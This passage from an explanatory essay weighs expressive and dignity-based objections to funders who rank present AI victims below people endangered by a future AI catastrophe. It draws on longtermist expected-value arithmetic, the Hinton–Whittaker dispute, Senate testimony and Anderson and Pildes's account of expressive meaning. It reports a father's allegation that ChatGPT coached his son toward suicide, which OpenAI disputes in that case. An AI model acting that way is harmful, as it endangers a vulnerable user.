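# Expressive and dignity-based objections to ranking AI victims by expected value

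## AI victims, catastrophic risk and ranking by expected value

A funder with a limited budget who ranks AI victims by expected value estimates how many lives each programme would save, weights each possible result by its probability, and funds the programme with the highest total. This often puts people whom AI systems are harming today below people who might die in a future catastrophe. Critics object that such a funder tells present victims they matter less (the expressive objection) and treats human beings as interchangeable (the dignity-based objection). Defenders reply that they expect any other ranking to save fewer people.

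*Present victims* are people whom an AI system has already harmed or is harming now. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a cheque fraud suspect. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state that by her account she had never visited. When she got out, according to her complaint, her home and car were gone (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Common Dreams, in *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*,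 counts at least 15 people in the United States whom police have wrongly arrested after a false match.

Other present victims are families. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died by suicide at 15, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In *From murders to suicides*, the Hindustan Times lists more such suits, some of them over killings in which the alleged attacker had used ChatGPT. These are allegations, and OpenAI denied them in the case of 16-year-old Adam Raine, blaming his misuse of the product.

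Children are the largest documented group. UNICEF estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in a single year. El Ciudadano reported the estimate, which is based on household surveys of children aged 12 to 17, in *UNICEF Reports 1.2 Million Children Affected by AI-Generated Sexualized Images*.

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes death or loss of control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Nobody has yet died in such a catastrophe, so anyone seeking funding to prevent one has to argue from a probability.

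### Triage and expected value

*Triage* means deciding whom to help first, or at all, when not everyone can be helped. The word is best known from battlefield medicine, where surgeons sort the wounded by urgency and chance of survival. A foundation also does triage when it divides its grants between legal aid for the wrongly arrested and research on AI safety, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

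The *expected value* of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

*Expected-value ranking* orders groups of victims, or the programmes that serve them, by the expected number of lives or amount of welfare saved per unit of resources. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people, and otherwise saving nobody, saves five lives in expectation (0.1 × 50).

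Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars and can pay for one of two programmes. The victims' programme is certain to prevent 200 deaths among people whom AI systems are harming now, such as chatbot users in a suicidal crisis. The catastrophe programme would lower by 1 in 10 million the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive.

- Victims' programme: 1 × 200 = 200 expected lives.
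- Catastrophe programme, counting people now alive: 1/10,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 800 expected lives.
- Catastrophe programme, counting 10^16 possible future lives as well: 1/10,000,000 × 10^16 = about 1,000,000,000 expected lives.

A *possible person* is someone who will exist only if people make certain choices or certain events occur. This includes everyone who will be born only if humanity survives the catastrophe. If we count only living people, the ratio of the catastrophe programme's expected value to the alternative's is four to one. Including ten quadrillion (10^16) possible people raises that ratio to five million to one.

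The catastrophe programme's lead is much less sensitive to error when possible people are counted. If the foundation has overestimated the risk reduction by a factor of ten, the programme saves 80 expected lives among the living, fewer than the victims' programme would save. With possible people included, the foundation would have to be wrong by a factor of five million before the order changed. In 9,999,999 cases out of 10 million, the only effect of funding the catastrophe programme is that 200 people die whom the foundation could have saved.

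Putting deaths on both sides also makes the choice simpler than it is in real life. Lipps lost six months in jail, a home and a car, and a count of lives saved would include none of this. A ranking by welfare would give her losses some weight, but only after someone had decided how many months in jail are as bad as one death. No programme can help Mathias Habib now. His parents want damages and restrictions on children's access to the chatbot, and a count of lives would include only the restrictions, because they might protect other children.

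### The longtermist case for the ranking

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom derived the figure of 10^16 future lives from two premises. The first, which he took from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. The second is that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. An *existential risk*, in Bostrom's usage, threatens humanity with premature extinction or with the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Reducing that risk by one millionth of one percentage point means reducing it by 1 in 100 million. Bostrom multiplied this by 10^16 lives and so valued the reduction at 100 million lives or more. The foundation in the invented example buys ten times as much risk reduction, which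 gives its figure of a billion lives.

He regarded 10^16 as the cautious figure, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With those included he put the lower bound at 10^52 lives. Even if that bound has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs in fact multiply out to 10^30 lives, ten billion times more than the figure he printed. Nothing in the argument hangs on the slip.)

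The sums rest on assumptions that Bostrom stated explicitly. Value is additive, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. A life of a given length and quality also has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. The contested part is the last assumption, which lets possible people make up for existing ones. Bostrom called this the simplest case and accepted that others might relax the assumptions. From it he derived "maxipok", a rule of thumb that people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He also argued that altruism was too scarce to use on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

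Bostrom's style of argument later came to be called *longtermism*. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define this roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time; the strong version makes it the top priority. Longtermism's central moral claim, according to Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that all the consequences of an action matter, and that their importance does not depend on when they happen. Longtermists disagree about what follows in practice. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* keeps the expected-value method but argues against maxipok, on the grounds that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value.

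For AI in particular the numbers come from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*. They needed a benchmark for the most good that money can do in the near future, and chose insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Against this they set an estimate for AI. Expert judgment, they reported, tends to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1 to 10 per cent. They assumed only 0.1 per cent over the coming century, and estimated that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent at least one in a hundred of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. A billion dollars then lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. (Ten million dollars would lower it by 1 in 10 million, which is the rate in the invented example.) What this is worth depends on how many people the future holds, and they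 worked with three estimates:

- With 10^24 future beings, their main estimate, each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives.
- With 10^18, it does as much as saving a million.
- With 10^14, their most restricted estimate, it does as much as saving 100, which is still 4,000 times the bednet figure.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not depend entirely on the view that it is good to bring more happy people into existence. "Person-affecting" views judge an outcome by whether it is worse for somebody. On these views, the unborn lose nothing by never being born, so most of the astronomical value of preventing extinction disappears. Greaves and MacAskill replied that an AI catastrophe might not empty the future. Superintelligent systems might take over, or a dictator might use them to entrench his rule permanently, and in either case a vast population could live on under bad conditions.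 Someone who doesn't care how many people there will be can still care how well they live. This reply works against most person-affecting views, but not against the narrowest, which do not allow comparisons between futures that contain different people. Greaves and MacAskill dismissed those views as implausible for that reason.

Another objection, which they considered one of the most plausible, concerns tiny probabilities. Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but a donor who takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. They called a rule that requires the gamble "fanatical", and conceded that a sound alternative might defeat their argument. They replied that the known alternatives have unappealing implications too, and that the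 probabilities are not so small for a whole society. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets against one-in-a-million risks, and 1 in 100,000 is larger than that. This is a fair answer for a government with a billion dollars to spend. But for the foundation with ten million, the probability is 1 in 10 million, which is smaller than the risks people wear seat belts for, and for a single donor it is far smaller still.

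These claims concern which outcome is better, but we do not always have a duty to bring about the better outcome. Greaves and MacAskill argued for such a duty in some cases with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. When a great deal is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies (such as a ban on torture whatever the benefit), and the agent's own prerogatives are comparatively minor, they argued, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best. They said that decisions about where to send charitable money meet all these conditions. Some philosophers object that tiny benefits to each of very many people cannot add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answered with the examples of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a voter, and a person deciding whether to cut carbon emissions. In each case the gain to any other individual is minute, yet in at least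 some of them the duty seems clear.

A footnote to those examples matters more for AI victims than anything in the main text. After an anonymous referee pressed the point, they granted that none of the examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, and that in this respect the examples are "perhaps relevantly dissimilar" to a choice between the near and the far future. They did not pursue this further.

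### Four contrasts

An *identified life* is a particular person known to be in danger. A *statistical life* is a life that someone predicts will be lost in a population, without knowing whose. People who argue about AI priorities tend to treat this contrast as if it always coincided with three others: present and future harm, certain and probable harm, and existing and possible people. They set "real people now" against "hypothetical people later".

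A case can easily have one of these features without the others. If police go on using face recognition as they do now, some innocent person will almost certainly go to jail because of it next year. That harm is future, near certain and statistical, and it will fall on somebody alive today. The 1.2 million children in UNICEF's estimate are present victims, but the number comes from a survey sample and nobody has a list of their names. Possible people can also be very likely to exist. Barring a catastrophe, millions of children who don't exist yet will be born in 2040.

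The table sets the invented example against the four contrasts, with the catastrophe programme split according to whose lives the foundation counts.

| Contrast | Victims' programme (200 lives) | Catastrophe programme, people now alive (800 expected lives) | Catastrophe programme, possible people (about a billion expected lives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present or future harm | Present: the harm is under way, though the deaths are still to come | Future | Future, most of it very remote |
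| Certain or probable harm | Certain, by stipulation | Probable: a 1 in 10 million chance that the money makes the difference | Probable, at the same odds |
| Identified or statistical victims | Mixed: one can find the users in crisis, but seldom tell which 200 of them would have died | Neither quite fits: everyone alive is in danger, and all die or none do | Statistical: nobody can name a single one |
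| Existing or possible people | Existing | Existing | Possible |

The entry "neither quite fits" reflects a difference between the catastrophe programme and ordinary schemes that save statistical lives. A road-safety scheme expected to save 800 lives will save about 800 people, and only their identities are unknown. The catastrophe programme will save either 8 billion people or nobody, and in principle one could list every beneficiary today. Each beneficiary's chance of survival rises by 1 in 10 million. Anyone who thinks unidentified people deserve less than identified ones will have trouble classifying these beneficiaries.

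It matters which contrast an objector has in mind, because an objection to one part of the ranking may not affect the rest. Someone who gives possible people no weight still faces a comparison of 800 against 200. Someone who thinks it reasonable to ignore a chance of 1 in 10 million has a reason to choose the victims' programme, but that reason doesn't depend on anyone being a present victim. It would count just as much against a long-shot scheme to help the wrongly arrested.

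### How soon, and how many are already alive

The contrast between existing and possible people matters much less if a catastrophe would come soon. The scenarios that worry people usually require general AI, so forecasts of its arrival roughly indicate who would be alive at the time. As an example of a short timeline, OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, though a company's target for its own product deserves some skepticism. Forecasters on the public platform Metaculus, in its July 2026 list of questions on AGI, expected a "weakly general" system in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

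*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a longer timeline. The median member of its expert panel gave an 80 per cent chance that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, or 2047 among forecasters with a strong track record. The panel set a high bar, requiring a system to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which explains some of the gap with Metaculus.

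About 130 million people are born each year, so roughly nine in ten of the people who will be alive in 2032 are already alive, as are about two in three of those who will be alive in 2050. If general AI arrives on either forecast date and a catastrophe soon follows, most of those who die will be people alive today, many of them now children. Some of them are already victims of AI. For example, a 13-year-old girl whose classmates made a deepfake of her will be 37 in 2050.

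So the case for the catastrophe programme need not rest on possible people. A commenter on the forum post *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* argues that spending on existential risk "doesn't depend on something like 'strong longtermism'", and suggests as a threshold cutting the risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion. For 8 billion people, that cut would save 80 million lives in expectation at just under $3,000 each, which is less than bednets cost per life saved.

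On the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill used for AI, a billion dollars lowers a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe by a hundredth, or 1 in 100,000. That saves 80,000 expected lives among 8 billion living people, at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. On these cautious inputs, the catastrophe programme outranks bednets only if possible future people are counted. If the probability of catastrophe is instead 5 per cent, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers that they cite, and the same spending still removes a hundredth of it, the cost falls to $250 per living person saved, a sixteenth of the cost with bednets. The break-even point is near 0.3 per cent. These figures assume that every such catastrophe kills everyone and that everyone at risk has already been born, and both assumptions favour the catastrophe programme. Whether present victims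 lose to other people alive today, or only to people who may never exist, therefore depends on whether the true probability is above or below 0.3 per cent, and on whether a billion dollars would really remove a hundredth of it. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates.

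## What critics say the ranking tells present victims

The expressive objection reached a wide audience in 2023, after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a remark on CNN. He had just resigned from Google to speak freely about machines becoming more intelligent than people, and he told CNN (2023) on 2 May that such machines might manipulate people to get what they wanted. The presenter, Jake Tapper, brought up Timnit Gebru, who had left Google after raising the alarm about AI, and asked whether Hinton wished he had supported such whistleblowers more. Hinton replied that they had "rather different concerns from mine" and that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines outsmarting people and taking over.

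Gebru had co-led Google's Ethical AI group. She and six colleagues worked on a paper about large language models, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). These systems learn from text on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and the paper warned that they would repeat and amplify the prejudices in it. Google told its employees to take their names off the paper, Gebru set conditions for doing so, and within days she was out. (She says that Google fired her. Google says that she resigned.)

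Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, answered Hinton within days in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She too had worked at Google, where she organised staff against a Pentagon drone contract. She found it "stunning" that anyone would say today's harms were not existential, when Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers feel them most acutely. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me." As she imagined his thinking, a man with millions of dollars and stakes in many AI start-ups loses nothing to present harms and fears only a machine that might displace men like him. She also pointed out that the early warnings had come mostly from women, particularly Black women and women of colour, whom the industry had found easy to ignore until it heard the same worry "from the father".

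Hinton and Whittaker used "existential" differently. Hinton meant a threat to humanity as a whole, which is close to Bostrom's usage, while Whittaker meant a threat to a person's own existence. In Hinton's sense the remark is nearly a truism, since hardly anyone expects biased language models to wipe out humanity. But Tapper had asked him about standing by a colleague, and as an answer to that question, "less existentially serious" sounds like a reason for not having done so.

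Hinton has given gentler versions. In PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he said that many other people already talked about bias and discrimination and that he wanted to talk about a different risk, which divides the work without ranking anyone. He told Rolling Stone that he hadn't dealt with Gebru at Google and had stayed out of the dispute because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. Asked whether he stood by the CNN remark, he said he still thought superintelligent machines were the more serious threat to humanity, though bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He kept the ranking but expressed concern for the people at the bottom of it. This did not satisfy the article's writer, who described him as more worried about "his hypothetical than the present reality".

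### Must the privileged be in danger first?

Whittaker put the objection more generally in an interview with Slate, *A.I. Doom Narratives Are Hiding What We Should Be Most Afraid Of*. Belshaw reprints the main passages in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. Whittaker said that people who stress existential risk imply, though they may not say so out loud, that everyone must wait for the most privileged to be in danger "before we consider a risk big enough to care about". She said "the structure of that argument" is that threats to minoritised people "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

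Whether an expected-value ranking has this structure depends on whom the funder counts. The foundation in the invented example can lower the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. Suppose the catastrophe would kill only the poorer half of humanity. If the funder counts only people now alive, lowering the risk saves 1/10,000,000 × 4 billion = 400 expected lives, twice as many as the victims' programme would save. If the catastrophe would kill the richer half too, the figure rises by 400. On this count, a rich person counts once, like everybody else, so Whittaker's description is wrong.

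Once the foundation counts possible people, she is much closer to being right. If the richer half survives and repopulates the Earth, most of the 10^16 future lives are still to come, and the loss is roughly the 4 billion dead. If the richer half dies as well, all of those future lives are lost too. Adding the second half of humanity raises the value of prevention from 400 expected lives to about a billion. Wealth itself doesn't affect this result, which would be the same whichever half died last. But if the most privileged are also the hardest to kill, because they can afford bunkers, the enormous numbers do appear only when the danger reaches them.

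### Low stakes for whom?

Matthew Raine (2025), whose son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, made a similar complaint in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. He told a US Senate subcommittee that September that ChatGPT had spent months coaching Adam towards suicide. Raine said that on the day Adam died, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a public talk recommending deploying AI systems to the world and getting "feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked the senators and Altman, "low stakes for who?" The talk was probably Altman's conversation at the TED conference, which The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI* (2025) dates to 11 April.

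Altman's word "relatively" compares these stakes with others, presumably those of more powerful systems to come. The comparison may well be correct, and Raine didn't dispute it. He asked whose stakes they were, much as Whittaker had asked who a threat was existential for. An expected-value total doesn't show how much any one person stood to lose. Adam Raine stood to lose his life, and his own loss would have been no greater if a million others had died too.

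Altman's position differs from a donor's, though, because he was defending how his company releases its products, and Adam was using one of them. The foundation in the example has put nobody in danger and is only deciding whom to rescue. Part of Raine's anger is at a company that, as he sees it, cared more about speed and market share than about young people's safety, and that part does not apply to a foundation that ranks victims.

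Raine also addressed the distinction between identified and statistical lives in his testimony. He cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week could be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Raine said OpenAI knows who these people are because it flags messages about self-harm internally. He also said it does not call their parents or the authorities. If he is right, some of these people are statistical lives only because the company has chosen not to look at who they are.

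In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, Joy Buolamwini objects to people who minimise existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important. She and Gebru had tested how well software classified faces, and Rolling Stone India reports that the error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 per cent for white men. Buolamwini applies her opponents' abbreviation for existential risk to present victims: "When I think of x-risk, I think of the people being harmed now". She calls such people "excoded", a term that covers the tenant whom a screening algorithm shuts out of a flat, the applicant whose CV a program rejects, and the patient whom a hospital's AI triage leaves without care. That patient has already lost out in the hospital's ranking, and she loses out again if a funder ranks her below the future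 victims of a catastrophe.

Buolamwini also objects to which harms people count. She borrows the sociologist Johan Galtung's term "structural violence", meaning harm that institutions cause by keeping people from what they need, and writes that AI systems "can kill us slowly". Most excoded people, like Angela Lipps, would not appear in a tally of lives saved. A funder could answer this objection by counting welfare and still rank the excoded second.

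In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argued that longtermists let "the sheer number of prospective people" drown out current moral problems. Her main example was climate change, which longtermists treat as less urgent than rogue AI because it will probably not kill everyone. She thinks this ranking supports treating the people already dying from climate change as "relatively morally insignificant". She called the attitude "theory-induced callousness" and noted that the losses fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups whom past injustice had made vulnerable.

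This criticism rests on an objection to the method. Crary argues that someone who measures wellbeing from no particular standpoint cannot see injustice, because seeing it takes knowledge of history and of how institutions work. Lipps's case illustrates this. A welfare sum would be the same if Lipps had lost her home and car to a flood and the six months to an illness instead of jail, so a better estimate of the welfare loss would not answer Crary's objection.

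Crary (2026) applied the criticism to AI directly in an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. She said that projections of how much digital wellbeing a future with superhuman AI would contain do not justify neglecting the harm that AI does now. She also quoted Hinton's phrase about existential seriousness as the view of "doomers" in general, but left out his later statement about confronting bias urgently, which appears in the Rolling Stone article she linked to for the phrase. Her target is broader than a ranking of victims. She accuses longtermists of excusing the companies that build advanced AI on the grounds that its benefits will outweigh the damage. "We may harm you, because others will gain" is a harsher principle than "we will help others before you", and evidence that people hold the first does not show what a foundation expresses by acting on the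 second.

Asher Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, makes the charge about value most directly, writing that longtermism "radically diminishes the value of the past and of humans alive today". His evidence includes Bostrom's comparison between a minute cut in existential risk and a billion human lives. Kessler takes this to mean that a billion lives are worth no more than, for example, a new framework for regulating AI. But Bostrom's comparison leaves the value of each living person unchanged and sets a far larger number beside it. Kessler needs a further reason to conclude that living people lose standing. He comes closest to giving one when he says that utilitarians understand people "as containing value", which would make people containers for it.

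He has better evidence in a passage from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In 2013, Beckstead wrote that it seemed plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. Here, everyone being ranked is alive and in the same danger. By Beckstead's reasoning, a rescuer who can reach only one of two chatbot users in a suicidal crisis should choose the one in Zurich over the one in Lagos. Beckstead was comparing the wider effects of saving them and did not claim that the Swiss user is worth more as a person, but the user in Lagos might still find that distinction hard to accept.

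### Three objections that are easy to confuse with this one

Most of these critics make several objections at once. In one interview, Whittaker says that Hinton's warnings show disregard for the people AI harms now, distract the public, concern something "largely kind of made up", and draw attention away from the handful of corporations that control the technology. Only the charge of disregard is expressive, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the other objections are true.

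Many sceptics say that the risk is speculative. *Nature* told its readers in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and the *Washington Post* called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical"; *Big bang, low bar* quotes both and disputes the *Nature* editorial. Whittaker argued that nothing suggests machine-learning models have a "spark of consciousness" and that people can still unplug the servers. Hinton had not mentioned consciousness on CNN. He was worried about intelligence and skill at manipulation, which a machine might have without being conscious. A sceptic of this kind thinks the funder's probability is too high, but doesn't object to ranking by expected value. With a lower probability, the same method will rank present victims first.

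Critics also say that the ranking serves companies. Crary said in a 2026 talk that Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin have funded the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, and that Buterin gave it $650 million in 2021. Buolamwini suggests that companies claiming to fear the end of humanity could show their sincerity by declining to release the tools they say might cause it. The companies' interest in the ranking is a good reason to check their figures. But a foundation that owns no AI shares and takes no AI money could do the same sums and still rank Lipps second.

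Researchers have tested the distraction claim, unlike the others, by checking whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, who came from the United States and Britain according to the Zurich research initiative DIZH. They showed participants news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants' concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings, and they worried much more about immediate risks than existential ones.

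*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her caution is right, because the experiments measured what members of the public worry about after reading headlines. Buolamwini's version of the claim concerns "valuable resources and legislative attention", which can shift without any change in public opinion. A Senate subcommittee can hold a limited number of hearings, and the foundation's ten million dollars can fund only one of the two programmes, however worried the public remains about wrongful arrests.

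Neither result would settle the expressive claim, because Hoes and Gilardi asked onlookers about their own worries, while the claim is about how a policy treats the people it ranks. If a hospital hung a sign at its entrance saying that patients from the poorest district matter less, those patients would have a grievance even if everyone received the same care. If an earthquake kept stories about false face matches off the front pages for a month, Lipps and the others would lose attention, but nobody would have slighted them.

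### The argument in four steps

None of these critics sets the expressive objection out premise by premise. Put together from what they say and aimed at a funder who ranks by expected value, it goes like this:

1. The policy puts present victims lower because their expected total is smaller.
2. Acting on that principle expresses that they matter less, or that they matter only as units of value.
3. Treating people on principles that express this is pro tanto wrong.
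4. So the ranking is pro tanto wrong.

An action is *pro tanto wrong* if it is wrong in one respect, even though the agent may be justified in doing it overall.

Premise 1 depends partly on arithmetic, and different numbers could reverse it. Altman's estimate of 1,500 people a week comes to 78,000 a year. That figure suggests how many people a prevention programme could reach, though not how many deaths the chatbot causes. If ten million dollars prevented 1% of those deaths for a year, it would save 780 lives, almost as many as the 800 living people the catastrophe programme is expected to save. At 2%, the present victims would rank first, provided that the foundation counts only living people.

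Putting present victims first would answer only half of premise 2. Only people ranked lower can complain that they "matter less", which is Whittaker and Raine's objection. Even people ranked first can complain about being treated as "units of value", which is closer to Kessler's objection. A chatbot user whose programme ranked first because it saved 1,560 lives rather than 800 could still object that the foundation had valued her only as one of the 1,560.

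Defenders of the ranking will object most to premise 2. The foundation ranks 200 people below 800 because 200 is fewer, and it counts each person equally, which appears to express equality. The critics therefore have to explain how acting on an egalitarian principle can express an inegalitarian attitude. Quotations from Hinton and Altman don't explain this, because premise 2 concerns the foundation's action. Hinton was comparing concerns in an interview, not allocating money. Kessler quotes Bostrom's description of past catastrophes as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", which could well wound a survivor of one. But a funder could act on Bostrom's calculations without ever using those words.

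Under Premise 3, the funder wrongs present victims by how it treats them, even if they never find out. Raine heard Altman's phrase and answered it in the Senate, but most present victims will never learn that a foundation has ranked them. A survey of whether victims felt hurt would therefore neither prove nor refute the premise.

The conclusion does not oblige the foundation to pay for the victims' programme, and not all the critics ask for that. Raine wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or else withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. Buolamwini says she is not opposed to preventing fatal AI systems, and points governments to the campaign for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A foundation could accept all four steps of the argument and still fund the catastrophe programme because it expects to save 600 more lives that way. To show that it should not, the critics would have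 to say how much the wrong weighs against those lives, and the argument does not include that comparison.

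## When a policy expresses an attitude towards people

A foundation can rank present victims second without telling them anything, so critics who accuse it of disregard need to explain how an action can express an attitude. The best-known account is *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the law professor Richard Pildes. They wrote it partly to explain why American courts sometimes strike down laws that have done no one material harm.

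To express a state of mind, in their sense, is to manifest it in something one says or does, as a shrug manifests indifference. The state of mind need not have caused the action. When cheerful musicians play a sad piece, the music still expresses sadness. Similarly, a law that denies Black people the vote expresses contempt for them even if the legislators who passed it felt none and only wanted to please white voters.

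Expressing an attitude also differs from communicating it. People communicate an attitude when they express it and intend others to recognise it by recognising that intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, but she hopes nobody notices. The difference matters here because critics often speak of what a ranking "tells" AI victims. A board that ranks programmes in private communicates nothing to Angela Lipps, who spent nearly six months in jail after a false face match, but it may still express an attitude towards her.

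### Attitudes and reasons

Anderson and Pildes describe an attitude towards a person as a set of dispositions to notice things about her, to have feelings about them, and to deliberate and act accordingly. A loving mother notices that her toddler is poking a key into an electric socket, feels alarm, and takes the danger as an urgent reason to stop him. If a father never takes his daughter's interests as a reason to help her, we say he doesn't love her. People express an attitude by acting on the reasons it gives them. The norms for expressing attitudes all have the form "take (or do not take) goal G as a reason for doing A."

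Three reasons for staying away from something, which they adapted from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, show why the form matters:

- I will not visit my mother in hospital, so that she does not catch my illness.
- I will not visit my mother in hospital, so that I am spared unpleasantness.
- I will not watch television, so that I am spared unpleasantness.

Avoiding one's sick mother for the sake of one's own comfort is callous. Staying away from the hospital is not wrong in itself, since a contagious visitor should do so, and neither is avoiding unpleasantness, if it only means giving up television. The callousness comes from treating one's comfort as a reason to avoid her. Anderson and Pildes therefore test an action by asking whether a person with the right attitudes would accept the agent's reason for it.

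A person who fails this test may still have done what they should. If a squeamish son is also contagious, he ought to stay away, even though his own reason for doing so is callous. Consequences also still matter under the test, because we show concern for people largely by bringing about what is good for them. Anderson and Pildes compare expressive norms to grammar, which constrains how people say things without giving them the goal of producing as many correct sentences as possible.

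A person suffers an *expressive harm* when somebody treats her according to a principle that expresses a negative or inappropriate attitude towards her. If your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn, you suffer the ugliness, the trouble of picking them up, and their disregard for your interests. If a gale blows the same bottles from their bin onto your lawn, you suffer only the ugliness and the trouble. If your neighbours dump the bottles there in plain view to declare that they are your enemies, you suffer a *communicative harm*, a kind of expressive harm in which the offender means to send you a message.

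American courts have similarly distinguished the attitude behind a policy from the harm it does. In the 1970s the Supreme Court reviewed Richmond's annexation of land, which had cut the Black share of the city's population from 52 to 42 per cent. The city had then drawn council wards that gave Black voters power in proportion to their numbers, and the Court held that the result was lawful. But it sent the case back for a finding on the city's purpose, saying that annexing the land in order to discriminate would be unlawful whatever the effect.

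### Whose reading decides?

The *expressive meaning* of an action or policy is the attitude it shows when read in its social context, whether or not anyone intended it. In Anderson and Pildes's example, a white hotel guest hands his car keys to a Black man standing at the entrance, mistaking him for the valet. The guest has failed to notice the man's suit and briefcase. He sincerely protests that he meant no offence, but he has still insulted the man.

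Anderson and Pildes also hold that the response of the people a law targets does not settle what the law means, though judges may take it into account. They discuss *City of Memphis v. Greene* (1981), in which Black residents challenged a traffic barrier that closed an all-white enclave to through traffic, most of which had Black drivers. Residents and expert witnesses testified to significant "insult and humiliation", but the Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose and no constitutional violation. Anderson and Pildes draw only the general principle from the case and do not say whether the Court judged the facts correctly.

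Most people can be wrong about what an action expresses. American men used to compliment female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this was consistent with respect. Feminists pointed out that men at work did not treat one another as objects of attraction, and that the habit fitted a long history of keeping women out of responsible jobs. Anderson and Pildes argue that the compliments were insulting to many women before people generally recognised it. So an action can have a meaning that the agent, the target and the public all miss, as long as the community could recognise it by looking hard enough at how the action fits the community's history and other practices.

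This rules out an easy argument on each side of the debate over AI victims. A funder cannot answer the objection just by saying that he values everyone equally, even if he means it. Critics cannot treat Matthew Raine's anger at the phrase "relatively low" stakes, or Meredith Whittaker's at Hinton's "existentially serious", as proof of what the phrase expressed, though it is evidence. But the critics may be right even though most people don't yet see the insult.

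Some theorists doubt that a body such as a foundation or company can have an attitude at all. Anderson and Pildes answer with the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea that a group has an attitude when its members have jointly committed themselves to expressing it as a body. For example, the members of a residents' association may all dislike a certain neighbour but still invite him to the street party because they have agreed to keep personal dislikes out of the association's decisions. The association is then friendly to him even though none of its members is. Conversely, trustees who each care deeply about people who are wrongly arrested could run their foundation on a principle that expresses indifference to those people.

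### Adler's doubt

In *Expressive theories of law*, published alongside Anderson and Pildes's article of the same main title, Adler concluded that theories on which a law's meaning bears on its moral status are unpersuasive. He was replying to legal scholars such as Dan Kahan, who had argued that a prison sentence condemns a crime, while a fine suggests that people may commit it if they pay.

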